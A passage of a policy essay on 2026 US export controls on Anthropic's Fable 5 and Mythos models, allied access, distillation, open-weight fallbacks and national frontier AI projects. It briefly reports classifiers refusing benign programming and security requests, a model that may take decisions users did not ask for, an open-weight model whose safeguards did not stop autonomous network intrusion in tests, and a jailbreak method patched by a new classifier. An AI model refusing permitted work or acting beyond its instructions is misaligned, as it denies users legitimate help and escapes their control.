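It is also unclear what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. The weights are the easiest thing to control, and the Diffusion Rule had, on paper, covered the weights of large closed models, but a customer who uses Fable 5 over the internet never receives them. Rozenshtein suggests that Commerce could instead treat certain answers, such as working attack code, as controlled technology. That might justify blocking those answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block them. The broadest theory is that any remote use of the model is an export. BIS had advised the opposite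 in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and all three opinions were still on its website in June.

No court had settled this question when the controls ended. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, had sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The November 2026 rule deals with chips and data centres and does not settle the question for models either.

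### Who lost service, and for how long

Legion LegalTech is one of the few affected customers whose name is public. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy, and that some companies' automated tasks stopped partway through. Ordinary contingency plans assume a fault that the supplier can repair, so they had not allowed for a supplier that was working normally but was forbidden by law to provide the service.

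The loss was smaller than in a total cut-off, because a customer in Warsaw could still switch to Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous leading model, or buy from another American developer. Customers lost the difference between Fable 5 and the next best model, and had the trouble of switching. They had also had only three days to become dependent on Fable 5. A similar order against a model that a health service had used for two years, or against every American developer at once, would do far more harm.

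Commerce restored access in stages, starting with Americans. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counts more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies in this group. For the next few days, allied governments could use neither model, although selected American infrastructure companies could use Mythos 5.

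Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that he lifted them after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and deal with security risks. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's method in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often, so foreign customers got back a slightly more restrictive product.

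Washington still has no published test for when it will withdraw a model. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework. Under it, Compliance Week reports, developers could give federal agencies up to 30 days to examine a model before release. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece in Transformer, points out that the White House disclaimed mandatory licensing in that order and then imposed a licence. The order gave allies no reason to expect the letter of 12 June.

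### What Washington ordered and what companies chose

Foreign users also lacked access to some American models because the developers decided not to sell them, and complaints about US limits tend to confuse these decisions with government restrictions. That spring, before any export order, Anthropic restricted an earlier version of Mythos to a handful of organisations because it judged existing safeguards insufficient. It released a public version less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

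A government request falls between an order and a free choice. On 26 June another developer announced that it had shown its next models to the government and, at the government's request, would first release them to a small group of partners whose identities it had shared with the government. The company called this a "short-term step" and expected wider availability within weeks. Its announcement doesn't indicate that it was legally obliged to agree, but two weeks earlier it had seen what could happen to a company that refused. Bove cites a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that Amodei had resisted.

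| Restriction in 2026 | Who decided | Effect outside the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Early Mythos for a handful of organisations | Anthropic | Nearly everyone waited, as most Americans did |
| Licences for all foreign users, 12 June | Commerce Department | Everyone lost both new models |
| Shutdown for US customers, 12 June | Anthropic, to comply with the order | None beyond the order itself |
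| Mythos 5 for trusted partners, 26 June | Commerce Department | Foreign organisations stayed cut off |
| Another developer's limited first release, 26 June | The developer, at the government's request | Customers outside the small group waited |
| Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, September | Anthropic | Ordinary customers could buy only Fable 5.1 |

The treatment of Glasswing's foreign members doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on extending Mythos 5 to more domestic and international partners, although the licence requirement had ended and the law no longer required this. In the same post, the company promised to expand US agencies' early access to its most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have accepted government approval of customers for their strongest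 systems. An allied government that is denied access may not be able to tell whether the developer or the US government excluded it.

Since July, the normal arrangement has been a general model for anyone who pays and one with looser safeguards for selected organisations. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic followed this arrangement for its September models, with Mythos 5.1 going to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

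### Buying instead of building

Access can remove much of the reason to build. Fable 5.2, a later version, costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.) Suppose that a civil service has 500,000 staff and that each uses a million tokens of input and 200,000 of output every working day:

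500,000 × ($8 + $8) × 220 days = $1.76 billion a year

This is very heavy use, as if each official had the model read several long books a day. A tenth of that use would cost $176 million. A frontier cluster costs three to five billion dollars, and its owner must also train a new model for every generation and find chips to run it for the staff. A finance minister comparing the two would nearly always choose the subscription.

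Cheap access also forces a national laboratory's model to compete at home with the best American one, and customers have no obligation to choose a worse model because it is domestic. Reliable access could therefore do more than chip limits to keep allies from building their own superintelligence.

Withdrawing access, by contrast, gives allies a reason to build their own models. President Macron warned after the directive that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny it in a crisis after that, so Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite the alliance. The comparison explains the incentive well but makes the likely result look too good, because a navigation system stays useful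 for years after launch, while a frontier model needs a more expensive successor almost at once.

A subscription is also a poor substitute for ownership in security work. Woodward and Rogoyski report that over 18 months the best public models went from almost no progress on a simulated attack against a company's network to completing more than half of it, at about £65 per attempt. Defenders can use the same skills. Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in the widely used SQLite database, and it was fixed before attackers could exploit it. But when ordinary Fable 5 customers ask for this kind of help, classifiers often flag the request and Opus 4.8 answers instead. The best defensive tool is Mythos, and its supplier decides which foreign institutions may have it. The loss is limited for now, since most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software.

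The case for ownership is much stronger if AI eventually becomes decisive in war and the economy. Anton Leicht, a policy writer who has generally been sceptical of national frontier projects, makes this case in *The Moonshot* (2026), an essay on the directive. He argues that if frontier systems give their owners a decisive advantage, other states must own one or live at the owners' mercy. He lists ways the premise could fail, for instance if models slightly behind the best turn out to be good enough. The premise is uncertain, but if it holds, a subscription to someone else's superintelligence would be a poor basis for national security, because the supplier could read the customer's questions, refuse some, and stop answering during the dispute in which the customer most needed help.

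### Using models to build the next one

A country that does want to build its own superintelligence can use American models to help with the research. Training a frontier system takes a great deal of programming, debugging and analysis of experiments, and current models can do some of this work. An allied laboratory with access gets this help without having paid to train the models.

How much this speeds up a project depends on how much of the project the model can help with. A standard formula from computing, Amdahl's law, gives the overall gain:

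overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of project time that the model can help with, and s is how much faster it makes that share. Suppose researchers spend half their time on work the model does five times faster, and the other half waiting for experiments to finish on the chips. Then p is 0.5, s is 5, and the project goes about 1.7 times as fast. Even if the model did its half instantly, the project would only go twice as fast.

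These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how access to models helps least where chips are scarcest. If a chip shortage keeps researchers waiting 80 per cent of the time, the same assistant makes the project only 1.2 times as fast, which makes up for very little of the missing compute.

The main counterargument is that a good AI assistant may find methods that need fewer chips. Barnett's study of 36 algorithmic innovations gives this some support, because researchers could have developed about half of them with eight H100s. A small laboratory with an excellent model might have a better chance than the formula suggests, but the leading laboratories would have the same model or a better one. Anthropic and a few partners had a version of Mythos for months before the public could buy Fable 5. A foreign laboratory that relies on public models therefore starts each generation late, even when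 no government intervenes.

The general product may also hinder a laboratory building a competing model. An Anthropic representative told Fortune (2026) the day after the launch that Fable 5 would at first block some benign requests. The laboratory can appeal such a block only to Anthropic, its competitor.

On these assumptions, a withdrawal of 19 days would have set the first laboratory back about a week, or less if it used Opus 4.8 in the meantime. After a permanent withdrawal, the laboratory would do 12 months of research each year while its competitors did what would take 20 months without assistance, and the gap would widen as the competitors' assistants improved.

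### Training on another model's answers

An outsider can also copy part of a model through distillation, which means asking the model many questions and training a second model on the answers. The copier never sees the weights, but the second model learns to imitate the first one's style, its ways of solving problems and some of its skills.

Training a model on another model's answers takes little money or computing power. At Fable 5.2's prices, 100 billion tokens of answers cost $4 million, not counting the questions. Training a one-trillion-parameter model on them takes 6 × 10¹² × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10²³ operations. The chips in the Diffusion Rule's default national allocation could have done that in about eight and a half hours. They would have taken about 60 days to train the same model from scratch on 17 trillion tokens.

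Distillation requires a capable model to train, because a weak one learns the style of an expert's answers more easily than the ability to work out new ones. The copy also picks up only what the copier thought to ask about. A state that relies on distillation will always be behind, because it can't copy a model until that model is on sale. Distillation helps a country reach level 4, training its own models some way behind the frontier, and may narrow the gap, but it doesn't teach the country how to make the original model.

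American developers try to prevent distillation anyway. Hawley reports in *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet* that Fable 5 sends the weaker Opus 4.8 some requests that look like distillation and some about biology, chemistry and hacking. Officials may have had the same concern in June. Tech Policy Press mentions a single-source report that the directive was partly a response to a China-linked group gaining access to Mythos and perhaps distilling it.

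Withdrawing a model stops customers from getting new answers but doesn't remove those they have saved, so it does little against copying that has already happened. By 12 June, a would-be copier had had three days with Fable 5, enough for a well-prepared group to collect a useful sample. An allied laboratory that stayed within the rules would mainly lose the best available model to measure its own work against.

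### Open-weight models as the fallback

Nobody can switch off a model whose weights a country has already downloaded, so open-weight models became the obvious alternative after June. CEPA argues that the directive made Chinese open-weight models more attractive by sending European and Asian customers looking for less erratic suppliers. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* likewise predicts that countries that fear a cut-off will turn to Chinese AI. These are predictions about buyers' behaviour, and neither establishes how many have switched.

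American companies such as Meta once led in publishing weights, but most of the leading open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The best evidence of how good the fallback is is a joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 by Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The assessment, published on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot announced the model, covers only hacking ability. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results.

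The first test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. A model has to turn each vulnerability into a working attack and earns partial credit for progress. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for the best previous open-weight model. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target. The strongest closed models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

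The second test was a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through in 32 steps. The gap was smaller here:

| | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full completions in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well, since one success is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The average number of steps is more informative, and together with the exploit results it suggests that Kimi K3 was clearly behind in mid-2026 but already able to break into a poorly defended network by itself. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The two institutes' tests can't show how many months behind it was, or whether the gap is similar in science or programming.

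The assessors had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities, but allied customers can't buy the models in that state. If Fable 5 keeps passing a Lisbon defender's requests to Opus 4.8, the defender's practical choice may be between Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3. In that comparison, the open-weight Kimi K3 is probably more competitive than the table implies. The defender can also use it without the work being reported to anyone. The same is true for attackers, and Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading.

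A state that runs Kimi K3 on its own machines can keep hospitals, courts and network defences working through a dispute with Washington. It can retrain the model for its own purposes, and use it to help with AI research or generate training data, which an American supplier might refuse to allow. It also keeps its secrets on its own premises. But it can't work out what Moonshot's training put into the model by inspecting its 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 may take decisions its user didn't ask for when instructions are ambiguous, so a ministry would have to set and enforce its own limits.

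The state also still depends on two foreign governments for better models. It needs the United States to permit, or at least not block, its access to more chips, and it needs Beijing to keep allowing Chinese developers to publish their models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite analysts who think Beijing could stop allowing this if, for example, someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. The state would keep the weights it had, but they would quickly become outdated because leading training runs have been growing about fivefold a year.

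A country is less exposed to a cutoff if it can train its own models. On the earlier assumptions, a state with the default allocation and competent researchers could train, in about a month in mid-2027, a model as capable as the best of two years before. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, that state would be roughly two years behind, and later more. A state that had only ever downloaded weights would be stuck with its last download until it had hired people and taught them to train models. It could still use AI independently, which is worth paying for, but it would have no independent way to get the next model.

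## Whether allies would reach the frontier without the limits

Six US allies offer a rough test of the third claim, that allies would build frontier systems if the limits were gone. The Diffusion Rule exempted Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Canada from its caps, and no US rule since has capped the number of chips their companies can buy. If chip limits were the main obstacle, at least some of them should be close behind the American leaders.

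None of the allies is near the frontier. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate in *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together have less computing power than the Amazon and Anthropic site at New Carlisle, Indiana. They know of no major AI cluster operating in South Korea. France plans gigawatt-scale sites, but they expect these at best to match what the industry's leaders built years earlier. Germany's flagship public supercomputer, JUPITER, has about 24,000 chips, each roughly as fast as an H100, which is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let Malta import.

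South Korea has published unusually full details of one national model. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) lists them in its index of national AI projects, CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. A consortium led by the phone company SK Telecom trained the model, A.X K1, from scratch under a government programme. It used between 1,024 and 1,536 of Nvidia's H200 chips for about 73 days. A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion of them on each token, and it learned from about 10 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives:

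6 × 3.3 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹³ ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which came out five months earlier, took about 250 times as much compute to train. An H200 calculates at the same speed as an H100, so 1,536 H200s come to about 24 million TPP. A buyer in a capped country could have imported that many in a year under the exception for small orders.

The six countries also lag in model quality. In the spring of 2026, all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models came from the United States and China, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, who rely on the April edition of the CNAS index. The August edition says "virtually all". The ranking comes from LMArena, a website where users pick the better of two answers, so it is a rough guide to ability. But a country with a model near the frontier would probably still appear in the top fifty.

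Japan has spent heavily. Together with the United Arab Emirates (UAE), it accounts for nearly two-thirds of the government-backed investment that CNAS has tracked outside the United States and China. But Woodward and Rogoyski describe Japan's aim as a fallback, with targeted domestic models and computing power, while it stays within global supply chains. Japan chose this more modest goal even though it could have bought as many chips as it could afford.

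### Investors who fear a future limit

Something other than caps is therefore holding these countries back. The comparison has a weakness, though, because investors may fear that an exemption will end, which could deter investment even in a country that has never faced limits. Someone thinking of funding a French laboratory in 2025 had to consider that US policy might change before the chips arrived. By the following summer, that investor had seen the US government cut off Anthropic's foreign customers without warning.

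This fear can't explain everything. DeepMind's founders sold to Google eight years before the first controls on AI chips. Some American companies have also fallen behind without facing export limits. Leicht points out that xAI now rents computing power to Anthropic, and that Meta's laboratory is still in internal turmoil. xAI and Meta each have more chips than any allied country.

Europe's "gigafactories" offer more direct evidence of what investors worry about. The European Commission announced plans for these large data centres, which governments and companies would fund together, in February 2025 and opened bidding for up to seven of them in July 2026. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that the Commission hopes to combine up to €10 billion of public money with at least €20 billion of private investment. But Alina Maria Stan's *Europe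 opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (2026) reports that only about €1 billion was committed when bidding opened.

Early interest in bidding was high, and the Commission received 77 proposals when it had expected four or five. The deadline for the largest sites has since moved from 12 November to 3 December, and then to 30 December. ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called the first delay very regrettable and said that member states had asked for time to arrange their financing and contracts.

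By late 2026 some of that interest had gone. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* relays interviews with three participants in the bidding and with industry experts. Their main worry was that very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. They were also unsure about the public money, which would cover 34 per cent of the cost of the chips but nothing for buildings, networks, staff or electricity. The rules also require computing power to be split evenly between training and running models, while the experts estimate that training makes up about 30 per cent of demand.

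American export rules are not among the complaints that Fakti.bg lists. The Commission has also signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the winners get chips. The complaints are weak evidence, since they come from a few unnamed people, and a company that rents out chips has different concerns from one that trains frontier models. Demand for training might also be low because European developers have already concluded that they can't compete. Still, when potential investors in European AI explained their hesitation, they cited customers and subsidies.

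American limits may have increased some kinds of spending. CNAS finds that governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024, and cites growing dependence on foreign technology as one motive. Concern about this dependence can discourage private investors while encouraging governments to spend, so the net effect on frontier training could be positive or negative.

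### Grid connections matter more than electricity prices

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of an AI data centre to find out why companies build where they do. The model includes construction, equipment, running costs, revenue, taxes and the time until the site opens. They changed one factor at a time and compared how much each change affected the project's value over its life.

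Delay had the largest effect. Opening a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt site in the United States more than $500 million, over 5 per cent of its total value. Losing the usual state tax incentives would cost about 60 per cent as much as the delay, and moderate tariffs on servers about a third as much. Even doubling electricity prices would cost less than the delay. This makes sense because most of the money goes on computing equipment, which costs about the same everywhere and quickly becomes outdated.

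If the Carnegie model is right, permits and grid connections hold Europe back more than electricity prices do. Governments often blame the prices, which Woodward and Rogoyski put at roughly twice the American level for industry. Germany comes last in the model's ranking because projects there take longest. The United States and the UAE are at the top, followed by Finland, Canada and India. This order is fragile, because the United States would fall to fifth, behind the other four, if its projects took a year longer.

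So Finland and Canada, which the Diffusion Rule exempted, could be good places for a frontier cluster, and France might be too. President Macron said in December 2026 that data-centre projects in France had reserved 25 gigawatts of power (Enikos.gr, *Μακρόν και Γέτεν κινητοποιούν οκτώ βιομηχανικούς κολοσσούς*, 2026). France had only 0.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity installed at the end of 2025, and a reservation doesn't guarantee construction. But a cluster of 100,000 chips needs 0.13 to 0.18 gigawatts, so electricity alone would not rule out a French frontier laboratory.

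The Carnegie study is about where companies would profit from building data centers, and most of the companies with the money to build them are American. A country that rose to the top of the ranking might get several huge campuses without being any closer to a frontier model of its own.

### Money, researchers and customers

American investors put nearly $286 billion into private AI companies in 2025, and five American companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, much of it for AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites these figures and concludes that no coalition of middle powers could match them. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion in one funding round, about twice what the EU hopes to gather from all sources for its gigafactories.

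A laboratory can train one good model without matching the spending of the whole American industry. Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections that developing a single frontier model in late 2027 will cost one to three billion dollars, which a government with a large budget could afford. The computing cluster and each later model would cost extra.

Governments can train less ambitious models much more cheaply. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates that Brazil or Mexico could train a usable model on H100s for $8 million to $14 million. That is around a hundredth of what a frontier model costs, which is a bargain for a government that mainly wants good Portuguese or Spanish. CNAS counts 21 government-backed projects that have trained below-frontier models from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024.

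The full index in CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) covers 184 projects in 67 countries, up from one in January 2023. The ten countries that spend the most account for about 90 per cent of the disclosed investment. Other countries' totals rarely exceed a few hundred million dollars each, less than a tenth of the price of a typical 100,000-chip cluster. CNAS concludes that very few countries have enough computing power, data, skilled people and money to build frontier models that can compete.

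The investment totals combine announced plans with signed contracts and money already spent. CNAS also counts only projects with government backing, so it can miss a laboratory that relies on private investors. Neither problem weakens the conclusion much, because counting plans as spending makes countries look stronger than they are, and a private laboratory near the frontier would be hard to overlook.

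The supply of researchers looks better. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), an Oxford report, argues that "bridge powers", its term for mid-sized economies with substantial AI abilities, could build frontier models together. It finds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from such countries or work in them. This overstates the current supply a little, because it counts someone who grew up in Lyon and now works in San Francisco. But it shows that allies have produced top researchers, and they may be keeping more of them. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a Stanford finding that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, including a fall of 80 per cent in 2025 alone.

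Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that staff account for a quarter to a half of the cost of developing a frontier model. They add that money alone doesn't buy the know-how the leading laboratories have accumulated. Researchers also move to places that have chips, so a country with few chips would have trouble recruiting them even if it matched American salaries. Chip limits could therefore do more harm than calculations of the chips needed for training suggest.

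A frontier laboratory also needs income to pay for its next model. American developers don't yet cover their costs from sales, and Woodward and Rogoyski think borrowing leaves these companies fragile. But investors keep lending because they expect enormous revenue later. A European or Japanese laboratory would have to persuade investors that it could take customers from companies with better models. In the meantime, a government would probably have to be both its investor and its main customer.

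Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state outside the United States and China is credibly on a path to independent frontier capability. They call it out of reach for states starting with little or nothing, and they think an attempt would take money from things that would protect the country better. Their paper is a draft that has not been peer-reviewed, and it draws on the CNAS index, so its conclusion is not independent of the index's. It also describes what governments were doing in mid-2026, when none was making an attempt on the scale of the leading companies, so it doesn't show what they could do if they tried.

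### A 500-billion-dollar attempt

In *The Moonshot*, Anton Leicht argues that no middle power could make a serious attempt to reach the frontier alone. Private investors outside the United States can't supply enough money, so governments would have to pay, and no single government could pay for it all. A country acting alone would also be too easy for Washington to pressure.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, he made an educated guess that the project would cost $500 billion over four years, including about three million Nvidia Blackwell chips. That is $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the five American companies expected to spend in 2026.

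Three million B200s would be equivalent to about 6.8 million H100s, roughly four times what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. They could finish the training run extrapolated for mid-2027 in about 54 days. At Woodward and Rogoyski's ratios, they would need 3.9 to 5.4 gigawatts of power, and the chips and buildings would cost between $90 billion and $216 billion. The rest of the budget would have to cover salaries, electricity, replacement chips and the premium for getting chips before other buyers. The estimate is therefore plausible, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

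Leicht wants each government to commit its whole share irrevocably on the first day, because Washington would try to buy members off one at a time. The money would go to a company that is built exactly like an existing frontier laboratory and pays engineers from other laboratories a great deal to join. Each government would appoint one official who understands the work to deal with the company's board, and would otherwise not interfere.

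His ideal coalition is the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan. He doubts that Britain, South Korea or Japan would reliably join, since each still hopes to get better terms from Washington by negotiating alone. The likely core is therefore the EU, Canada and Australia, joined by some smaller countries. The three that might stay out have some of the most useful assets, including British researchers and the Korean and Japanese companies that supply memory and machinery to the chip industry.

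The project would need American chips and, at the start, probably American coding agents too, because these agents now do much of the work in leading laboratories. Leicht suggests buying access to the agents for as long as an American company will sell it, and using them to build replacements. Advanced chip factories need machines made by the Dutch company ASML, so the coalition could offer to keep supplying these machines only to the American side in return for a share of the chips.

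Leicht expects that the United States would object to a project to match its best models. Washington has just blocked Fable 5 because of what it might do in the wrong hands, and would have little reason to export the chips for a European version that it couldn't control. He also expects pressure in unrelated areas, such as tariffs, intelligence sharing and support for Ukraine. He says the project would be less difficult if markets were open and there were no retaliation to fear.

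So American limits probably aren't stopping a European frontier laboratory today, because nobody has tried to build one at that scale, but they could well stop a future attempt. The control group can't rule this out, since none of its six countries has ever ordered enough chips to test whether the United States would allow it. Leicht thinks a project might get around the limits because officials in Washington, having seen earlier European attempts fail, might not take it seriously until the chips were already installed.

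The interviewer suggested a cheaper plan, a "fast follower" laboratory that stays a few months behind the leaders and publishes its weights. Leicht replied that a laboratory that did all its own work more slowly would cost nearly as much as a frontier one and would never have the best product to sell. Copying the leaders would be cheaper, Leicht said, but only for as long as they let outsiders use their best models. If the danger is that the United States gains a decisive advantage during its lead, a model that arrives months later doesn't remove that danger.

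Leicht himself expects that the project won't happen, and he would still prefer allies to work with the United States. Treasuries would be reluctant to borrow their share for a project with no clear customers, and the price keeps rising. He thinks a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the cost, because competition for chips gets harder and American laboratories move further ahead. Governments tend to see the need several months too late, so they could spend years agreeing to budgets that are no longer large enough.

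In a reply in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj calls the essay the best thing written on the subject but reasonably warns that it could become a case for doing nothing. If only a $500 billion project counts, a government with $5 billion has an excuse to spend it on something else, even though that sum would buy a good deal of protection against losing access to a foreign AI service. It wouldn't buy a place at the frontier, though, and guywj doesn't really disagree with the essay on that point.

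### Projects that pool money and chips

The Oxford *Blueprint* is more optimistic than Leicht about compute. It argues that if bridge powers coordinated their existing, planned and "within-reach" capacity, they would probably have enough to produce frontier models in the next few years. But it concedes that keeping up would probably take much more investment. It reports that the EU had about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power and the United States had 75 per cent.

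On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched a pooled project, the European Future AI Initiative, with the European Commission, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The Diffusion Rule would have capped Luxembourg and Poland and exempted the other five countries.

According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, the founders of EFAI, an AI laboratory launched by seven European countries, value the resources for its first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the American chip company AMD and the German group Schwarz, have pledged €800 million over five years, part of it in computing time and engineering help. The seven governments are considering contributing 100 million chip-hours a year for five years. The non-profit laboratory will hire the researchers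 and divide the chips among projects, starting in the second quarter of 2027.

A hundred million chip-hours a year equals about 11,400 chips running nonstop. If they are as fast as H100s, they could match Grok 4's training compute in three and a half years. The founders plan instead to work on models of the physical world, new learning methods, simulation and tools for scientific research, which university teams can't afford and investors consider too far from a product. This is a sensible use of a billion euros. If one of the new methods needed much less computing power than today's, Europe might reach the frontier that way, but nobody can plan on that.

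The table compares the projects by size.

| Project | Size in H100s |
|---|---|
| Training cluster for A.X K1, South Korea | Up to 1,536 |
| European Future AI Initiative, if governments give the hours | 11,400 |
| JUPITER, Germany | 24,000 |
| Default allocation for a capped country | 50,000 |
| One EU gigafactory with 100,000 B200s | 227,000 |
| Colossus 2, United States, November 2026 | 1.5 million |
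| Leicht's coalition project | 6.8 million |

If the EU built all seven gigafactories and put 100,000 B200s in each, they would together have about 1.6 million H100s' worth of computing power, slightly more than Colossus 2 already has. But the chips would be spread over seven sites, and half the capacity would go to running models. The target for opening the sites is mid-2028 (Andrei Stan, *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație*, 2026). An EU envoy said on 30 November 2026 that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026). By that estimate, Europe would have until the end of May 2028 at the latest, shortly before the gigafactories are due to open.

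These projects wouldn't free Europe from American chips either. Eight large European companies, including ASML, Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, presented joint plans in Paris on the day of the launch. One plan is for a centre to design advanced chips, but *BMW, Nokia și Airbus își unesc forțele* (2026) describes it as serving carmakers, aerospace, defence and robotics. The centre aims to produce its first designs in 2028 and won't manufacture anything.

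### The Gulf states

The Gulf has plenty of money and electricity, so the argument is different there. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the UAE has put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. At $3 billion to $5 billion per 100,000 chips, that would pay for at least about three million chips. The UAE is also near the top of the Carnegie ranking because large projects there get power quickly, but a war that delayed those projects by 18 months would lower it to fourth.

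The gap is clearest in Saudi Arabia. Its national AI company, Humain, plans to spend more than $100 billion and to build 2,200 megawatts of data-centre capacity. At Woodward and Rogoyski's ratio of power to chips, that capacity could run 1.2 to 1.7 million chips. At their price of nearly $40 billion per gigawatt, it would cost about $88 billion, which is within the planned budget. The first American authorisation, in November 2025, covered 35,000 chips, or 2 to 3 per cent of the number that capacity could run.

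This doesn't prove that licences are holding Humain back. Most of the 2,200 megawatts is still a target, and Humain can't use a million chips until it has powered data centres to put them in. Woodward and Rogoyski also list execution as a risk. But unless the US government approves far larger orders, a Humain that builds on schedule will have the money and electricity for many more chips than its licences allow, which is not true of any European country.

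The UAE could buy American AI chips without a licence until 2023, and it didn't reach the frontier in that time. But this shows little about what it could have done with both money and free access to chips, because the $148 billion came later, when the licence requirement was already in force. Leicht thinks the UAE had almost no bargaining power in the 2025 talks, and that getting any chips at all was already hard. A government in that position could not have asked for enough of them to compete with the American companies in its own country.

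Researchers may be the next shortage. The UAE has trained its own Falcon models, but Woodward and Rogoyski note that much of the hardware expertise there is still American. The UAE could probably recruit researchers more easily than most countries, since it can pay what frontier labs pay and a large cluster would attract them. The July 2026 regulation freed Emirati government agencies from the licence requirement, so this can now be tested. If an agency installs a frontier-sized cluster and still can't produce a frontier model, the real shortage was people, whereas success would mean the earlier licences had probably been holding the country back.

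## Whether blocking allies is the purpose

Even if an Emirati ministry trained a frontier model, and so showed that the earlier licences had held the country back, that would not show whether Washington had intended them to. Showing intent requires separate evidence, which differs between the Diffusion Rule, the June 2026 directive and the November 2026 rule. Different officials wrote each of these for different reasons.

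### What "deliberate" can mean

Officials may intend to block allies. If so, they would see a Polish superintelligence as a policy failure even if Poland had never let a chip leak to China. Or they may have another goal, such as keeping chips out of China, and go ahead knowing that allied laboratories will suffer. People tend to call that deliberate too, although these officials would let Poland build its system if they could stop the leaks another way. And sometimes officials don't consider allied laboratories at all.

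A provision that only holds allies back would be good evidence that blocking them is the aim, as would a restriction that stays in force after an ally has removed every other reason for it. Exemptions, consultations and compensation suggest that officials foresaw the harm to allies and accepted it, since they tried to reduce it. Haste, damage to US interests and a quick reversal after complaints suggest that nobody considered the allies.

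These differences affect what an ally should do. Better security may win over officials who accepted the block only as a downside of pursuing another goal, if it helps them achieve that goal, but it won't win over officials who want the ally blocked. An ally that nobody considered mainly needs a responsive contact in Washington.

People within a government can also have different aims. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024), published a month before the Diffusion Rule, drew on dozens of interviews to describe three camps among the people likely to shape US policy. One wanted to keep cutting-edge AI inside a small club of close allies, which would exclude countries such as India, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the UAE. Another wanted to spread American technology abroad as fast as possible. The third wanted to trade access for concessions.

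Some people in Washington did want roughly the outcome critics describe, though for India and Turkey rather than for Britain or Japan. Winter-Levy traces their thinking to a June 2024 memo by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expected AI to transform the balance of power within years. They feared that a host government could seize a data centre on its soil or steal a model from it. They also argued that a race among three or four AI powers would be harder to keep safe than a race between two. The second argument applies even to a country that never leaks anything, so blocking would be the purpose for anyone who acted on it.

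### Who accuses Washington, and of what

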